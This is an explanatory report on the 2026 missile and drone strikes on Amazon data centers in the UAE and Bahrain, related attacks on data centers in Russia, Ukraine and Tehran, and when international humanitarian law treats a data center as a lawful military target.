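Washington and Tehran exchanged fire daily for about two weeks in July after their June memorandum broke down. On July 21 the Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*), and it made similar claims on July 22 and 24. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on one of Batelco's data centers on July 18 and 21 and on a second Amazon site on July 22 and 24.

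Outsiders had trouble checking these claims because the US government had asked two American satellite companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, to limit the images they release of the region. Bloomberg used less detailed images from a European satellite. The images showed damage at both sites but not how much, according to *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*, Clubic's French summary of Bloomberg's report. The strikes made no visible difference to Amazon's customers because the Bahrain region was already down. BTW Media noted that the AWS status page showed no new disruption after the first July claim.

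### What Amazon could not recover

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore any data held only in its Bahrain region. In the UAE, the loss covers data held only in the zone that burned on March 1, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones and has promised an update on the Bahrain region in early 2027.

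Most customers had already left Bahrain by April, so the loss fell on those who had stayed and had no copy elsewhere. Some of them may have had little warning, because a company that rents a finished service, such as a hosted database, may not know or control where its provider keeps the backups. *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, an American database company that rents servers from Amazon, warned customers that the company could not move or restore databases that existed only in Bahrain.

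The UAE has since made exceptions to its data laws, letting some organizations move their data abroad while Amazon makes repairs. Because the exceptions came after the strikes, they help only organizations whose data is still intact.

The outage shows how severe the damage to a cloud region can be, but its total cost is unknown. Neither Amazon nor the two governments have said how many customers lost data or what that data was worth.

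### Iran's stated reasons

Iran's explanations have changed over the year. In March, Fars said that Iran had struck to "identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work, according to the translation in TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. This implies that Iran did not know what the servers were doing and hoped to find out from what stopped working.

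In April the Guard called its strike a punishment for assassinations the day before and the "first practical warning" to an enemy that had ignored earlier ones, according to The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain*. It threatened to completely destroy Amazon's operations in the region if the killing of Iranian officials continued. In July it again gave a military reason, saying the Bahrain site processed information for the American army. Tehran generally considers any facility the US military uses for strikes on Iran a legitimate target, NDTV reports. By November, Iran's top security official was talking about crashing the American stock market.

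These statements are good evidence of how Iran wanted others to see the attacks, but weaker evidence of why it carried them out, because a military reason sounds more lawful than an economic one. Iran could plausibly have meant to disrupt enemy military computing, punish Gulf states for hosting American companies and forces, frighten investors, or do all three.

### Disrupting military computing

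Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it hosts Maven, a system that helps American forces analyze intelligence. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) says that the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, running on AWS, for intelligence assessments and to identify targets during the strikes on Iran. Amazon and Google also have long-standing contracts with the Israeli military.

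But Amazon has data centers around the world, and nobody has shown publicly that any of this work ran in the UAE or Bahrain. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud work in the United States. He acknowledged that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other information not used in operations. Amazon has declined to comment on Iran's claims.

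The data centers may have hosted military work despite the lack of public proof, since armed forces rarely say where they keep their data. Iran probably didn't know whether they did, because cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building and can quickly move work between regions. RUSI therefore concludes that Iran would have had little confidence that it could disrupt military computing, though it would have welcomed any sign that it had. Whether military work would have made the sites lawful targets is a separate question.

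The July strikes are especially hard to explain as an attempt to interrupt American military operations, because they hit a data center that was already offline. Amazon's customers had not been able to use the Bahrain region for about three months. Iran could have been trying to prevent repairs, or it might have believed that the buildings housed other equipment.

### Making host states pay

The second aim fits the rest of Iran's campaign better. During the same days in March, Iran also hit airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities in countries that host American forces. Bahrain, which has the main US naval base in the region, suffered heavier attacks in July than Kuwait or Jordan. On this reading, Iran struck the data centers because they were valuable civilian targets in states it wanted to punish.

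Data centers have some advantages as targets. An attack on one can interrupt banking and shopping for people who live far from the explosion, which RUSI says brings the war home to them. It also threatens a business that Gulf governments hope will replace some of their oil income. If those governments station air defenses around data centers, they have fewer left for other places.

The strikes harmed the host states but have not changed their policy in the way Iran would want. The UAE joined the fighting against Iran, and Washington eased the UAE's access to AI chips in July. Iran may have hoped only to make other governments more reluctant to host American companies. If so, a better test than the UAE's behavior would be whether a country that was about to approve an American data center turned it down because of the strikes. There is no clear example so far.

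### Frightening investors

RUSI and Soliman both think Iran wanted to scare investors. RUSI argues that the strikes damaged the Gulf's reputation as a peaceful, neutral place to do business. Iran could have done this by hitting any foreign company's data center, including one owned by China's Alibaba. But American technology companies account for much of the US stock market's growth, so attacking them also puts pressure on President Trump.

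Iranian state media promoted the idea that investors were leaving. In April the state broadcaster reported that Amazon had announced it would leave the region, according to Asia+'s *Iran announced a strike on Amazon’s data center in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon had instead asked customers to move their work out of the affected regions, and it has since said that it remains committed to customers in both countries.

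Soliman argues that the attempt failed. In his view the Gulf's main attractions are the same as before the war. He points out that Ukraine's defense technology industry grew under Russian bombardment, and that South Korea built up its heavy industry after President Nixon began to withdraw American troops. Governments that consider an industry vital tend to invest more in it when someone threatens it.

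Like his comparison with Taiwan, these examples are weaker evidence about American companies, which can build elsewhere. Soliman reported in May that some American companies had adopted a wait-and-see attitude, which is much of what Iran would have wanted. He also wrote before the July strikes and before Amazon announced that customers had permanently lost data.

The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. RUSI tried to explain what Iran hoped to achieve and did not claim that Iran had succeeded. It also wrote that the reasons for building in the Gulf remained. RUSI considers several aims possible, so even if Iran failed to drive investors away, it could still have punished the UAE or shown what its drones can do.

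On the evidence so far, the best explanation for the March strikes is that Iran wanted to punish the host states, because that also explains its other civilian targets. Its later threats are better explained as an attempt to frighten investors.

### Threats since March

Soon after the first strikes, Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Later in March the Guard named 18 companies as potential targets. Seventeen were American, including Google, Meta and Apple, and the other was the Emirati company G42, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*, a summary of an Al Jazeera report. G42's inclusion suggests that Iran did not intend to spare local partners. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in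 Bahrain* notes that the April 1 strike in Bahrain came one day after the Guard threatened American technology companies. That timing made the later threats more believable.

In April an Iranian video singled out Stargate UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* describes this as a threat of complete annihilation. Iran is not publicly known to have attacked the site since. It could be holding back because destroying the most valuable American-linked data center in the region might bring the United States fully back into the war.

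In the spring, Iran raised the possibility of attacking the undersea cables that cross the Strait of Hormuz. In October, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that cables, data centers and AI facilities could come under attack in a new war with the United States. The Red Sea is an even more important cable route, providing more than 90% of the data capacity between Europe and Asia, according to TeleGeography. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen have attacked ships there.

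Undersea cables are easy to damage, even by accident. In February 2024 a cargo ship disabled by a Houthi missile probably cut three with its anchor. Two more broke near Jeddah in September 2025, slowing internet access in the Middle East and South Asia. Repair ships need permits and guarantees of safety to work in a war zone, so an outage there could last much longer than usual.

Doug Madory, an internet analyst, told the publication Rest of World in March that closing both the Red Sea and Hormuz routes would be "a globally disruptive event." But cutting cables is a poor way to target one company, because many networks share each cable and the damage would also reach countries that Iran has no dispute with.

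**Ghalibaf's data authority.** In October, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced on X a forthcoming "Persian Gulf Data Management Authority" but did not explain what it would do. He warned governments, investment funds and companies in the region that they would face "our coercive action" if they gave funding, equity, land or energy to AI or data companies that assist military aggression, according to Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet. Gulf states provide all of these to American data centers. His warning is the clearest Iranian statement that the threat applies to a project's funders as well as its operators.

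Rezaei repeated his threat in a CNN interview, which reports date to either November 29 or 30. He said that if Trump resumed the war, Iran would strike American companies' data centers in the region, causing a crisis worse than the one of 1929. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet."

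About half a dozen analysts told CNN that he was greatly exaggerating, according to Știrile ProTV. They expected a large, sustained Iranian campaign to seriously damage Gulf economies, but not the American economy or the global internet. The Gulf projects are also small compared with America's data centers. Technology shares could still fall sharply after an attack if investors took it as bad news for the whole industry, though that would be much less severe than a depression.

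### How a threat can work without another strike

An investor deciding whether to build a data center has to consider the chance of losing it. Suppose a campus costs $30 billion and should earn 10% a year. If the investor sees a 1% chance each year that an attack will destroy it, the expected loss is $300 million a year, and the expected return falls to 9%. If a new threat from Iran raises that estimate to 3%, the expected loss rises by $600 million to $900 million a year, and the expected return falls to 7%, before Iran has fired anything. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real odds.

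The March strikes make this kind of threat much more effective, because investors could previously treat an attack on a commercial cloud region as a remote possibility. Madory compared the data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." The comparison works better for planned sites than for existing ones, because the owner of a finished data center can't reroute it like a ship and can only defend or abandon it.

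A threat can also delay a project that still looks profitable. If a company expects to know in a year whether the war is over, it may prefer to wait, especially if it can build somewhere else in the meantime. The host country then loses a year of income and perhaps its place in the company's plans. A lull in the fighting may not bring investment back quickly, because companies need to believe that the attacks will not start again.

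However, Iran can't easily use the same data centers both to scare off investors and to deter Washington. Rezaei threatened that Iran would strike if the United States resumed the war. That threat works only if there are valuable American sites in the region and Iran leaves them alone as long as Washington holds back. Ghalibaf's demand that nobody fund such companies undermines it, because if the companies all left, Iran would have no sites to threaten. Either the two officials want different things or Iran has not settled on a strategy.

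More attacks on civilian technology would also be risky for Iran. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that they could widen the war and further damage Tehran's relations with its neighbors. Iran's threats are therefore believable in a renewed full-scale war, when it would have less to lose, but less believable during the current limited fighting.

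### Investment and insurance since the strikes

Before the war, Trump's May 2025 tour of the Gulf produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, including Stargate UAE, and Amazon committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia. Such pledges often take years to result in buildings, and some may never do so. Companies' actions on particular projects since March are better evidence of the strikes' effect.

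| Project | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Brookfield and the Qatar Investment Authority, $20 billion | Brookfield confirmed after the strikes that it would go ahead (Soliman, May) |
| Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Saudi Arabia | Both companies still planned to launch by the end of 2026 (Hindustan Times, September) |
| Microsoft's 200-megawatt data center in Abu Dhabi | Under construction (Hindustan Times, September) |
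| First phase of Stargate UAE | Under construction, but OpenAI had not signed a lease (Hindustan Times, September) |
| Later phases of the 5-gigawatt campus | The UAE is revising its plans (The Times of Israel, September) |
| Amazon's UAE region | Amazon is replacing damaged equipment (Help Net Security, September) |
| Amazon's Bahrain region | No restoration date (Help Net Security, September) |

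Most projects already under way have continued, which supports Soliman's view. The doubts mainly concern decisions companies had not yet made, such as OpenAI's lease and the later phases of the campus. This is to be expected if the threat works mostly by causing delay, because a company saves little by stopping a building it has mostly paid for but can put off signing a new contract at almost no cost.

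The table can't show how much investment the strikes prevented. Companies don't announce when they drop the Gulf from a list of possible sites, so the public record probably understates the effect. But OpenAI may have held back for reasons unrelated to Iran, such as the price of the lease or its own finances. A good estimate would require knowing which projects companies were considering before the war, and they rarely publish those.

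There is even less information about insurance. Gulf News lists higher insurance costs among the possible effects of renewed attacks but gives no figures. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so the owner of a Gulf data center has to buy separate cover, find a government willing to share the risk or bear any loss itself. If lenders insist on cover that no insurer will sell at a reasonable price, a project can fail even though its owner is willing to take the risk. There is no public data on premiums or refusals to show whether this has happened in the Gulf.

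## When a data center is a lawful target

An attacker may lawfully strike a data center only if it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker must limit the harm to civilians. Neither Iran nor Ukraine has shown publicly that the data centers it hit were military objectives.

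The test is part of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which binds both sides in a war no matter who started it. It appears in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but the test still applies to them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

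### The two-part test

An object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose. A warplane does so by its nature. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure has no military nature. Location matters mainly for a data center inside a military base. Most cases therefore depend on the data center's current use or on its purpose, which means its intended future use.

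The contribution has to be real but doesn't have to be large. In their March 2026 analysis for Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt give the examples of a data center that processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI. One that only stores personnel files on park rangers would not qualify. The owner having a contract with the Pentagon is not enough either, because the data center itself has to serve the military.

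The advantage from destroying a data center must also be military. Schmitt excludes political, economic and psychological gains, including general pressure on an enemy to give up. A strategic asset is therefore not necessarily a military objective. Losing a gigawatt campus could set an American AI company back by months, but if the campus only trains commercial models, destroying it would not weaken any army in the current war.

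The United States takes a broader view of what contributes to military action. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual includes objects that support an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability," such as oil that the enemy exports to pay for its war. Most states and scholars, including Schmitt, reject this view. Almost every business in a country at war helps pay for it somehow, and a government that loses revenue may borrow or cut other spending instead of fighting less.

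Other states could use the American view against American companies. Amazon pays taxes to a government at war with Iran, so Iran could argue that Amazon's data centers sustain the American war effort. A defender of the American view could answer that oil provides a large part of some governments' income, while one cloud region provides almost none of the US government's. But that answer would be weaker if AI provided a large share of a country's income.

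### Future use and cases of doubt

An attacker does not have to wait until the enemy's army starts using an object. Schmitt would allow an attack if the evidence is reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the army will use it. It isn't enough that someone could convert it to military use.

Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, read the rule more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough evidence, and that servers might qualify because of their specific capabilities. They also warn against presuming that any data center is a target.

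The difference matters for AI infrastructure because the same chips can run a chatbot or military software. If capability were enough, an attacker could argue that almost any large AI campus in an enemy country is a lawful target. Schmitt's reading protects civilian sites much better, though it may force an army to wait until a threat is closer.

Under the prevailing view, an attacker must treat an object as civilian if its status is in doubt. The Pentagon revised its manual in July 2023 to require commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Commanders don't need absolute certainty. Klonowska and Schmitt say that the acceptable level of doubt depends partly on the target's value and on how many civilians would suffer if the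 attacker were wrong.

The attacker must also do everything feasible to check the target before striking. This is difficult with cloud computing. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept in March 2026 that even the providers often can't see what a data center supports.

Buzatu (2026) argues in *Bombing Clouds* that an army's software has real military value and can't be ignored just because civilians share the building. Buzatu also rejects treating every shared cloud site as military, because that would abandon the presumption of civilian status.

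### Buildings that armies and civilians share

The law has no separate category for dual-use facilities, which serve civilian and military users at once. Under the majority view, if an army uses part of a building in a way that meets the test, the whole building becomes a military objective, even if most of its users are civilians.

The attack must still be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians can't be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. For example, if a cyber operation could cut off the army's servers just as well, the attacker might have to use that instead of a missile.

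States disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of the building counts as civilian harm. Suppose an army uses 200 of a data center's 10,000 servers. The United States and Israel hold that if the attacker can't strike those 200 separately, it can leave the other 9,800 out of the calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the loss of the 9,800 still counts.

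| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian servers in the same building | Does not count | Counts |
| Civilians inside | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to neighboring civilian buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Foreseeable deaths or injuries from lost services | Counts | Counts |
| Inconvenience, such as a late food delivery | Does not count | Does not count |

The disagreement is about single buildings. If a site has several buildings, an attacker has to judge each separately. Schmitt compares this to a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel. The other tanks remain civilian, and the attacker may not target them.

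Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a service counts when it does not lead to death, injury or physical damage, and about whether data is an "object" at all. No treaty in this area explicitly mentions data, according to the ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026). If data is not an object, an attacker who destroys a company's only copy of its records has to count at most the broken servers, not the records.

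The outages caused by the strikes on Yandex affected taxi apps and glucose monitors, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026). If a monitor's failure harmed a person with diabetes, that harm would count against the attack as long as the attacker could have foreseen it, but a longer wait for a taxi would not count.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are stricter than either side of this debate. They argue that bombing a shared data center risks being indiscriminate even if an army uses it, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. The Protocol prohibits attacks whose effects an attacker can't limit as the law requires. But the expert manual they cite is about cyberattacks, in which an attacker may be able to choose a narrower method, so their argument is weaker when a bomb is the only way to stop an important military system.

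The people who work in a data center are usually civilians, whatever runs on the servers. They lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an enemy might claim that employees who refine AI models for identifying targets are doing so. That claim would be much harder to make about a technician who repairs the cooling.

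### What armies run on commercial clouds

Much of the work under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's contract with Amazon and three other cloud companies, is kept separate from civilian customers' work. Microsoft and Amazon run cloud regions that only the Pentagon can use, The Intercept reports. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said that a data center supporting the contract is targetable. His claim is easy to accept for a region reserved for the Pentagon, but it is too broad if it covers every data center the four companies own.

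The division is less clear at Google, which says the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and separate networks with no connection to the internet. Providers can also store military and civilian data on the same hardware and separate them with software. That may be enough to keep the military data secret, but a missile that hit the hardware would destroy both sets of data.

Other armed forces also rely on these companies. Microsoft and Amazon have worked with the British Ministry of Defence since 2021 on a battlefield cloud called StormCloud, and NATO signed a contract with Google Cloud in November 2025, according to Moffet and Travers. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities they could not get from government data centers alone.

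American forces reportedly used Claude in their strikes on Iran, and apparently kept using it after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Some Amazon data centers probably supported this work, but that does not show that the ones in the Gulf did.

There is some reason to think American forces did not use the Gulf data centers. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on its own premises, unless an official authorizes an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt did not know whether an official had authorized one for the Gulf. They also point out that armies like to run AI close to the fighting because it shortens delays. So if American forces used the Gulf sites at all, they more likely did so to run AI than to store data.

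### Four hypothetical cases

A campus that runs only a consumer chatbot with 100 million users is not a military objective, however much money or prestige its owner would lose in an attack. This would still be true if a few soldiers used the chatbot for personal tasks, such as finding recipes. If an army began planning operations through ordinary accounts, the chatbot might make a real contribution to military action, but an attacker would need good evidence that this work ran at that campus.

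Suppose an army runs targeting software in one of a cloud site's four buildings. Attacking that building would probably meet both parts of the test, but the other three would remain civilian. If the building also stores a hospital's patient records, the attacker has to consider who might die without them. The building can quickly become civilian again if the provider moves the software elsewhere, unless there is good evidence that the army will use the building again.

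Past use, such as training an earlier version of a model, does not make a data center a lawful target either. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at an Amazon data center in Indiana. Kalpouzos told The Intercept that such a site could become a lawful target if it were currently training a model for military operations, for instance by improving how the model classifies objects.

The third case is an unfinished campus that its owner has promised to an army. A signed contract reserving a particular building would be strong evidence of future military use, and Alcala and Nasu would probably accept it. A press release about a "partnership" would be much weaker evidence. The attacker also has to show a definite advantage. Such an advantage is plausible if the building will open next month and the war is likely to continue, but speculative if it will open in three years. Construction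 workers are civilians, so the attacker has to count their expected deaths and injuries.

Finally, suppose an army keeps the same intelligence files at five sites, so that destroying one leaves four complete copies. Experts disagree about this case:

- UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says that an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backups.
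- Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one copy still offers a definite advantage, but such a small one that it would justify little harm to civilians.
- Alcala and Nasu think that it might not offer enough advantage for the site to qualify at all.

An attacker might plan to destroy all five sites that hold copies of an army's data. Several NATO countries declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. On that view, the attacker could count the loss of every copy as an advantage, but would also have to count the harm to civilians at all five sites. Storing copies at five sites instead of one therefore makes the data safer but may expose more civilians to attack.

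The answer is simpler if the five sites share the work of running a model instead of each keeping a copy of the same files. Destroying one would give the attacker a clear advantage, because the army would lose about a fifth of its computing until it found more.

### Iran's strikes, and those on Tehran

When Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain, it began an armed conflict with both, so the rules on targeting applied to its strikes on Amazon's data centers. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if no armed force was using the data centers or was almost certain to use them later. There is no public evidence of such use. They do not make a final judgment because Iran might have had information that outsiders lack.

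Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. That is plausible, but whether a strike is a war crime depends partly on what the attackers knew and intended, and there is little public evidence of either. The more cautious conclusion is that Iran has not justified the strikes.

Iran's own explanations do little to justify the strikes. Iran said it struck the data centers to find out what they did for the enemy, but an attacker has to determine that before striking. Iran has also said that the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Hickey and colleagues. If that were true of a particular building, it could be a lawful target. Use by Emirati or Bahraini forces could also make it one, since both countries were parties to the conflict.

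Iran described its April strike in Bahrain as punishment for assassinations, but punishing an enemy is not a military advantage. The July strikes are harder to justify based on current use, because Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline. Iran would need evidence that an army was about to use the site or was still using other equipment there.

A bad motive does not by itself make a strike on a military objective unlawful. If Iran hit a data center that was running American targeting software, the attack could be lawful even if Iran also hoped to frighten investors. But that hope wouldn't make a civilian data center a military objective. Iran has also threatened American technology companies, but an attacker has to judge each building and can't declare a whole company a target.

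The United States and Israel reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran in early March. One reportedly had links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights organization. Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge whether these strikes were lawful. A data center that the Guard used to run its communications or plan its attacks would be a lawful target, but a link could also mean a much weaker connection, such as part ownership.

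On March 11 a missile hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to an article published by Georgia Tech. The strike's legality could depend on whether war-sustaining objects are lawful targets. If the bank only handled the government's money, most states would consider the data center civilian, but the United States could argue that it sustained Iran's war effort. If the same servers also managed weapons deliveries, the data center could be a lawful target under either view.

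SMEX argues that nobody should treat data centers as lawful targets. This is more a proposal to change the law than a description of it. A complete ban on attacking them would protect civilian services, but it would also let an army shelter its most important systems in any data center.

### The Russian and Ukrainian strikes

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by Russia's and Ukraine's attacks on each other's data centers. According to ANNA News' *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (2026), the paper finds that Ukraine's strikes may have violated the law because Kyiv did not confirm that the sites had a military use. ANNA News is a partisan Russian outlet with an interest in emphasizing Ukrainian violations, but the reasoning it reports is consistent with what Schmitt has written about other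 strikes.

Retaliation is legally the weakest of the reasons Ukraine and its supporters have given for the strikes. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers and "we responded," according to UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded*. A senior official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show that both sides could play this game, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*. Article 52(1) of the Protocol prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks do not entitle Ukraine to hit a civilian data center in return.

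A much better argument, also reported by Politico, is that the strikes were meant to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), a Ukrainian article, says that Russian data centers coordinate military supplies and process intelligence, but it offers no evidence. If Ukraine has evidence that a particular Yandex building is used this way, that building could be a lawful target, but Ukraine would need separate evidence for any other building.

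In an earlier attack, in July 2026, Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries and killed eight workers. Zelensky justified the attack by saying the warehouses supplied components for making drones. Schmitt wrote that this, if true, would make them military objectives, although Ukraine would still have to consider the harm to the workers. A similar claim about Yandex's data centers would be easier to defend than retaliation.

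Kyiv also says its strikes target the revenue that funds Russia's war, according to *L'Ukraine détruit les centres de données russes dédiés à l'IA* (2026), a French news report. This is close to the American war-sustaining argument, which most states reject. Justifying a strike by the damage it does to Russia's AI industry has the same legal weakness, because the loss of Yandex's supercomputers could hurt Russia for years without affecting its army in this war.

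Zelensky also said the attacks had reduced Russian disinformation on social media. CNA's *Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian data centres* notes that later reports cast doubt on this. Even if the attacks did have this effect, it would not be enough to make them lawful. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict, said that hosting bots or propaganda accounts does not make a data center a lawful target, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

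Ukraine also struck a Sberbank data center that was still under construction, according to Mint. An unfinished building has no current use, so Ukraine would need evidence that the Russian military was going to use it. Ownership by a state-controlled bank would not be enough.

Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI told Politico that the strikes likely violated the law. On the public evidence he is probably right, but armies often keep their intelligence secret, and the legality may differ from building to building. Russia has to meet the same standard for every Ukrainian data center it hits. It can't assume that the Ukrainian state depends on an ordinary one, especially since Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, as DIESL notes.

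### The duty to separate and protect

Article 58 of the Protocol and customary law also require governments to take feasible precautions to protect civilians on their own side from enemy attacks. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) emphasizes peacetime decisions, because where a government puts data centers and how it protects them may determine the risks to civilians once a war begins.

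The most effective precaution is to keep military computing out of civilian data centers. South Korea has a separate data center for its defense ministry, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army that needs a commercial provider can rent separate buildings or use the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it has to share, it can at least avoid sites that host hospital or banking systems.

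Moffet and Travers compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area and think states should physically separate military and civilian computing. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, doubt that this is always possible. When an army buys an ordinary commercial service, the provider may be unable to separate the army's work from that of other customers. The law requires only what is feasible, but a government that never asked its provider for a separate building would struggle to show that separation wasn't feasible.

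This duty is harder to assign when the data center is abroad. The UAE controls the land under Amazon's data centers there but may not know what runs on them, while the Pentagon knows where its own software runs but doesn't decide where the UAE allows data centers to be built. UNIDIR says that states and companies still need to clarify who is responsible for what. A host state could partly address this problem by requiring providers to disclose any foreign military work and keep it away from sites that serve civilians.

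Hickey and colleagues also suggest that companies publicize that their data centers are civilian, because an attacker has to take that information into account. This could help a company whose sites are all civilian, but a company with military customers would have a harder choice, since describing nine of its ten sites as civilian would draw attention to the tenth.

If a government neglects these precautions and mixes military and civilian work, it may put people in greater danger, but the law still requires an attacker to verify the target and limit the harm.

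### Data centers in neutral countries

An army can use a data center in a country that is not at war. Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025. UNIDIR warns that if data centers become common targets, a country at war might feel compelled to attack ones far from the fighting, which could draw in more states.

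A data center in a neutral country might contribute to military action and still be unlawful to attack. The law of neutrality makes a neutral country's territory inviolable, and the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force against another state except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Some governments argue that a state may act in self-defense on neutral territory if the neutral government is unable or unwilling to stop that state's enemy from using the territory, but others reject this.

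It is unclear whether a neutral government must stop a foreign army from renting cloud servers. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality lets neutral countries leave telegraph and telephone cables open to countries at war, as long as they treat both sides equally. Cloud servers that only carry messages resemble a telephone network. The comparison is much weaker when the army uses them to choose targets, because the neutral country is then providing something closer to a military headquarters.

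## What states learn from each other's attacks on data centers

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers in 2026, and the United States and Israel reportedly did so in Tehran. The order of events is only weak evidence that the others followed Iran's example, because Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centers, and Russia had already spent years attacking other parts of Ukraine's infrastructure. Even so, any government considering such an attack can now study what these strikes achieved and how the victims responded.

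### Four meanings of "precedent"

SMEX warned that the attacks on Amazon could set a dangerous new precedent. A precedent is an earlier act that, along with the response to it, changes what a later actor thinks is permitted, feasible or safe. The word covers four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A contribution to customary law | Many states carry out or accept such attacks because they believe the law allows them |
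| Proof that an attack works | The attack achieves something the attacker wanted, and other governments can see that it did |
| Evidence of how others punish it | The attacker pays a price, or escapes one, for this attack in particular |
| A justification others can borrow | A later attacker cites the earlier attack, or copies an argument it would not have used otherwise |

Customary law usually changes slowly. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as a general practice accepted as law, so states must act in a certain way and believe that the law permits or requires it. A few strikes by one government are not a general practice. The attacker's explanation also matters, because the court held in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States that a state that breaks a rule but claims an exception confirms the rule instead of weakening it.

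Russia, and Iran in some of its statements, claimed that the data centers they hit were serving the enemy's armed forces. The law already requires something like this of a target, so the claims support the rule even if they are false. A government would do more to change the law if it openly argued that an army may bomb a data center for its economic value and other governments accepted the argument. Iran's November threat to cause an American depression comes close to that argument, but Iran did not present it as a legal claim.

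An unlawful attack can still achieve the attacker's aims, and other governments may see success in effects the attacker never planned. SMEX reports that the British company Pure DC paused all its investments in the Gulf after one of its data centers in the UAE was damaged. One company's pause is a modest result, but a government that wants to scare investors away from a rival would notice it.

### How governments responded to the Gulf strikes

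The best-documented American and Gulf responses were to Iran's campaign as a whole. The United States was already bombing Iran when the first drone hit an Amazon data center, so it had no obvious way to show that it was punishing Iran for attacks on data centers in particular. The UAE joined the fighting, but most of the drones and missiles Iran had fired at the country were unrelated to Amazon.

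Some responses did concern data centers. The UAE let some organizations move their data abroad and began revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, and the United States made it easier for the country to import AI chips. These steps dealt with the damage, the future risk or the alliance, but none addressed whether an army may attack a data center.

Other governments can therefore learn little from the Gulf about the consequences of attacking a data center. Iran suffered heavily in the war, but it would probably have suffered about as much if it had not attacked Amazon's data centers. A government that attacked a foreign data center in peacetime, however, could start a war.

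It is unclear whether the UN Security Council or General Assembly has specifically addressed the attacks on the data centers. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has studied the subject, but its research does not commit any government. A resolution naming data centers would be better evidence of what states think the law is.

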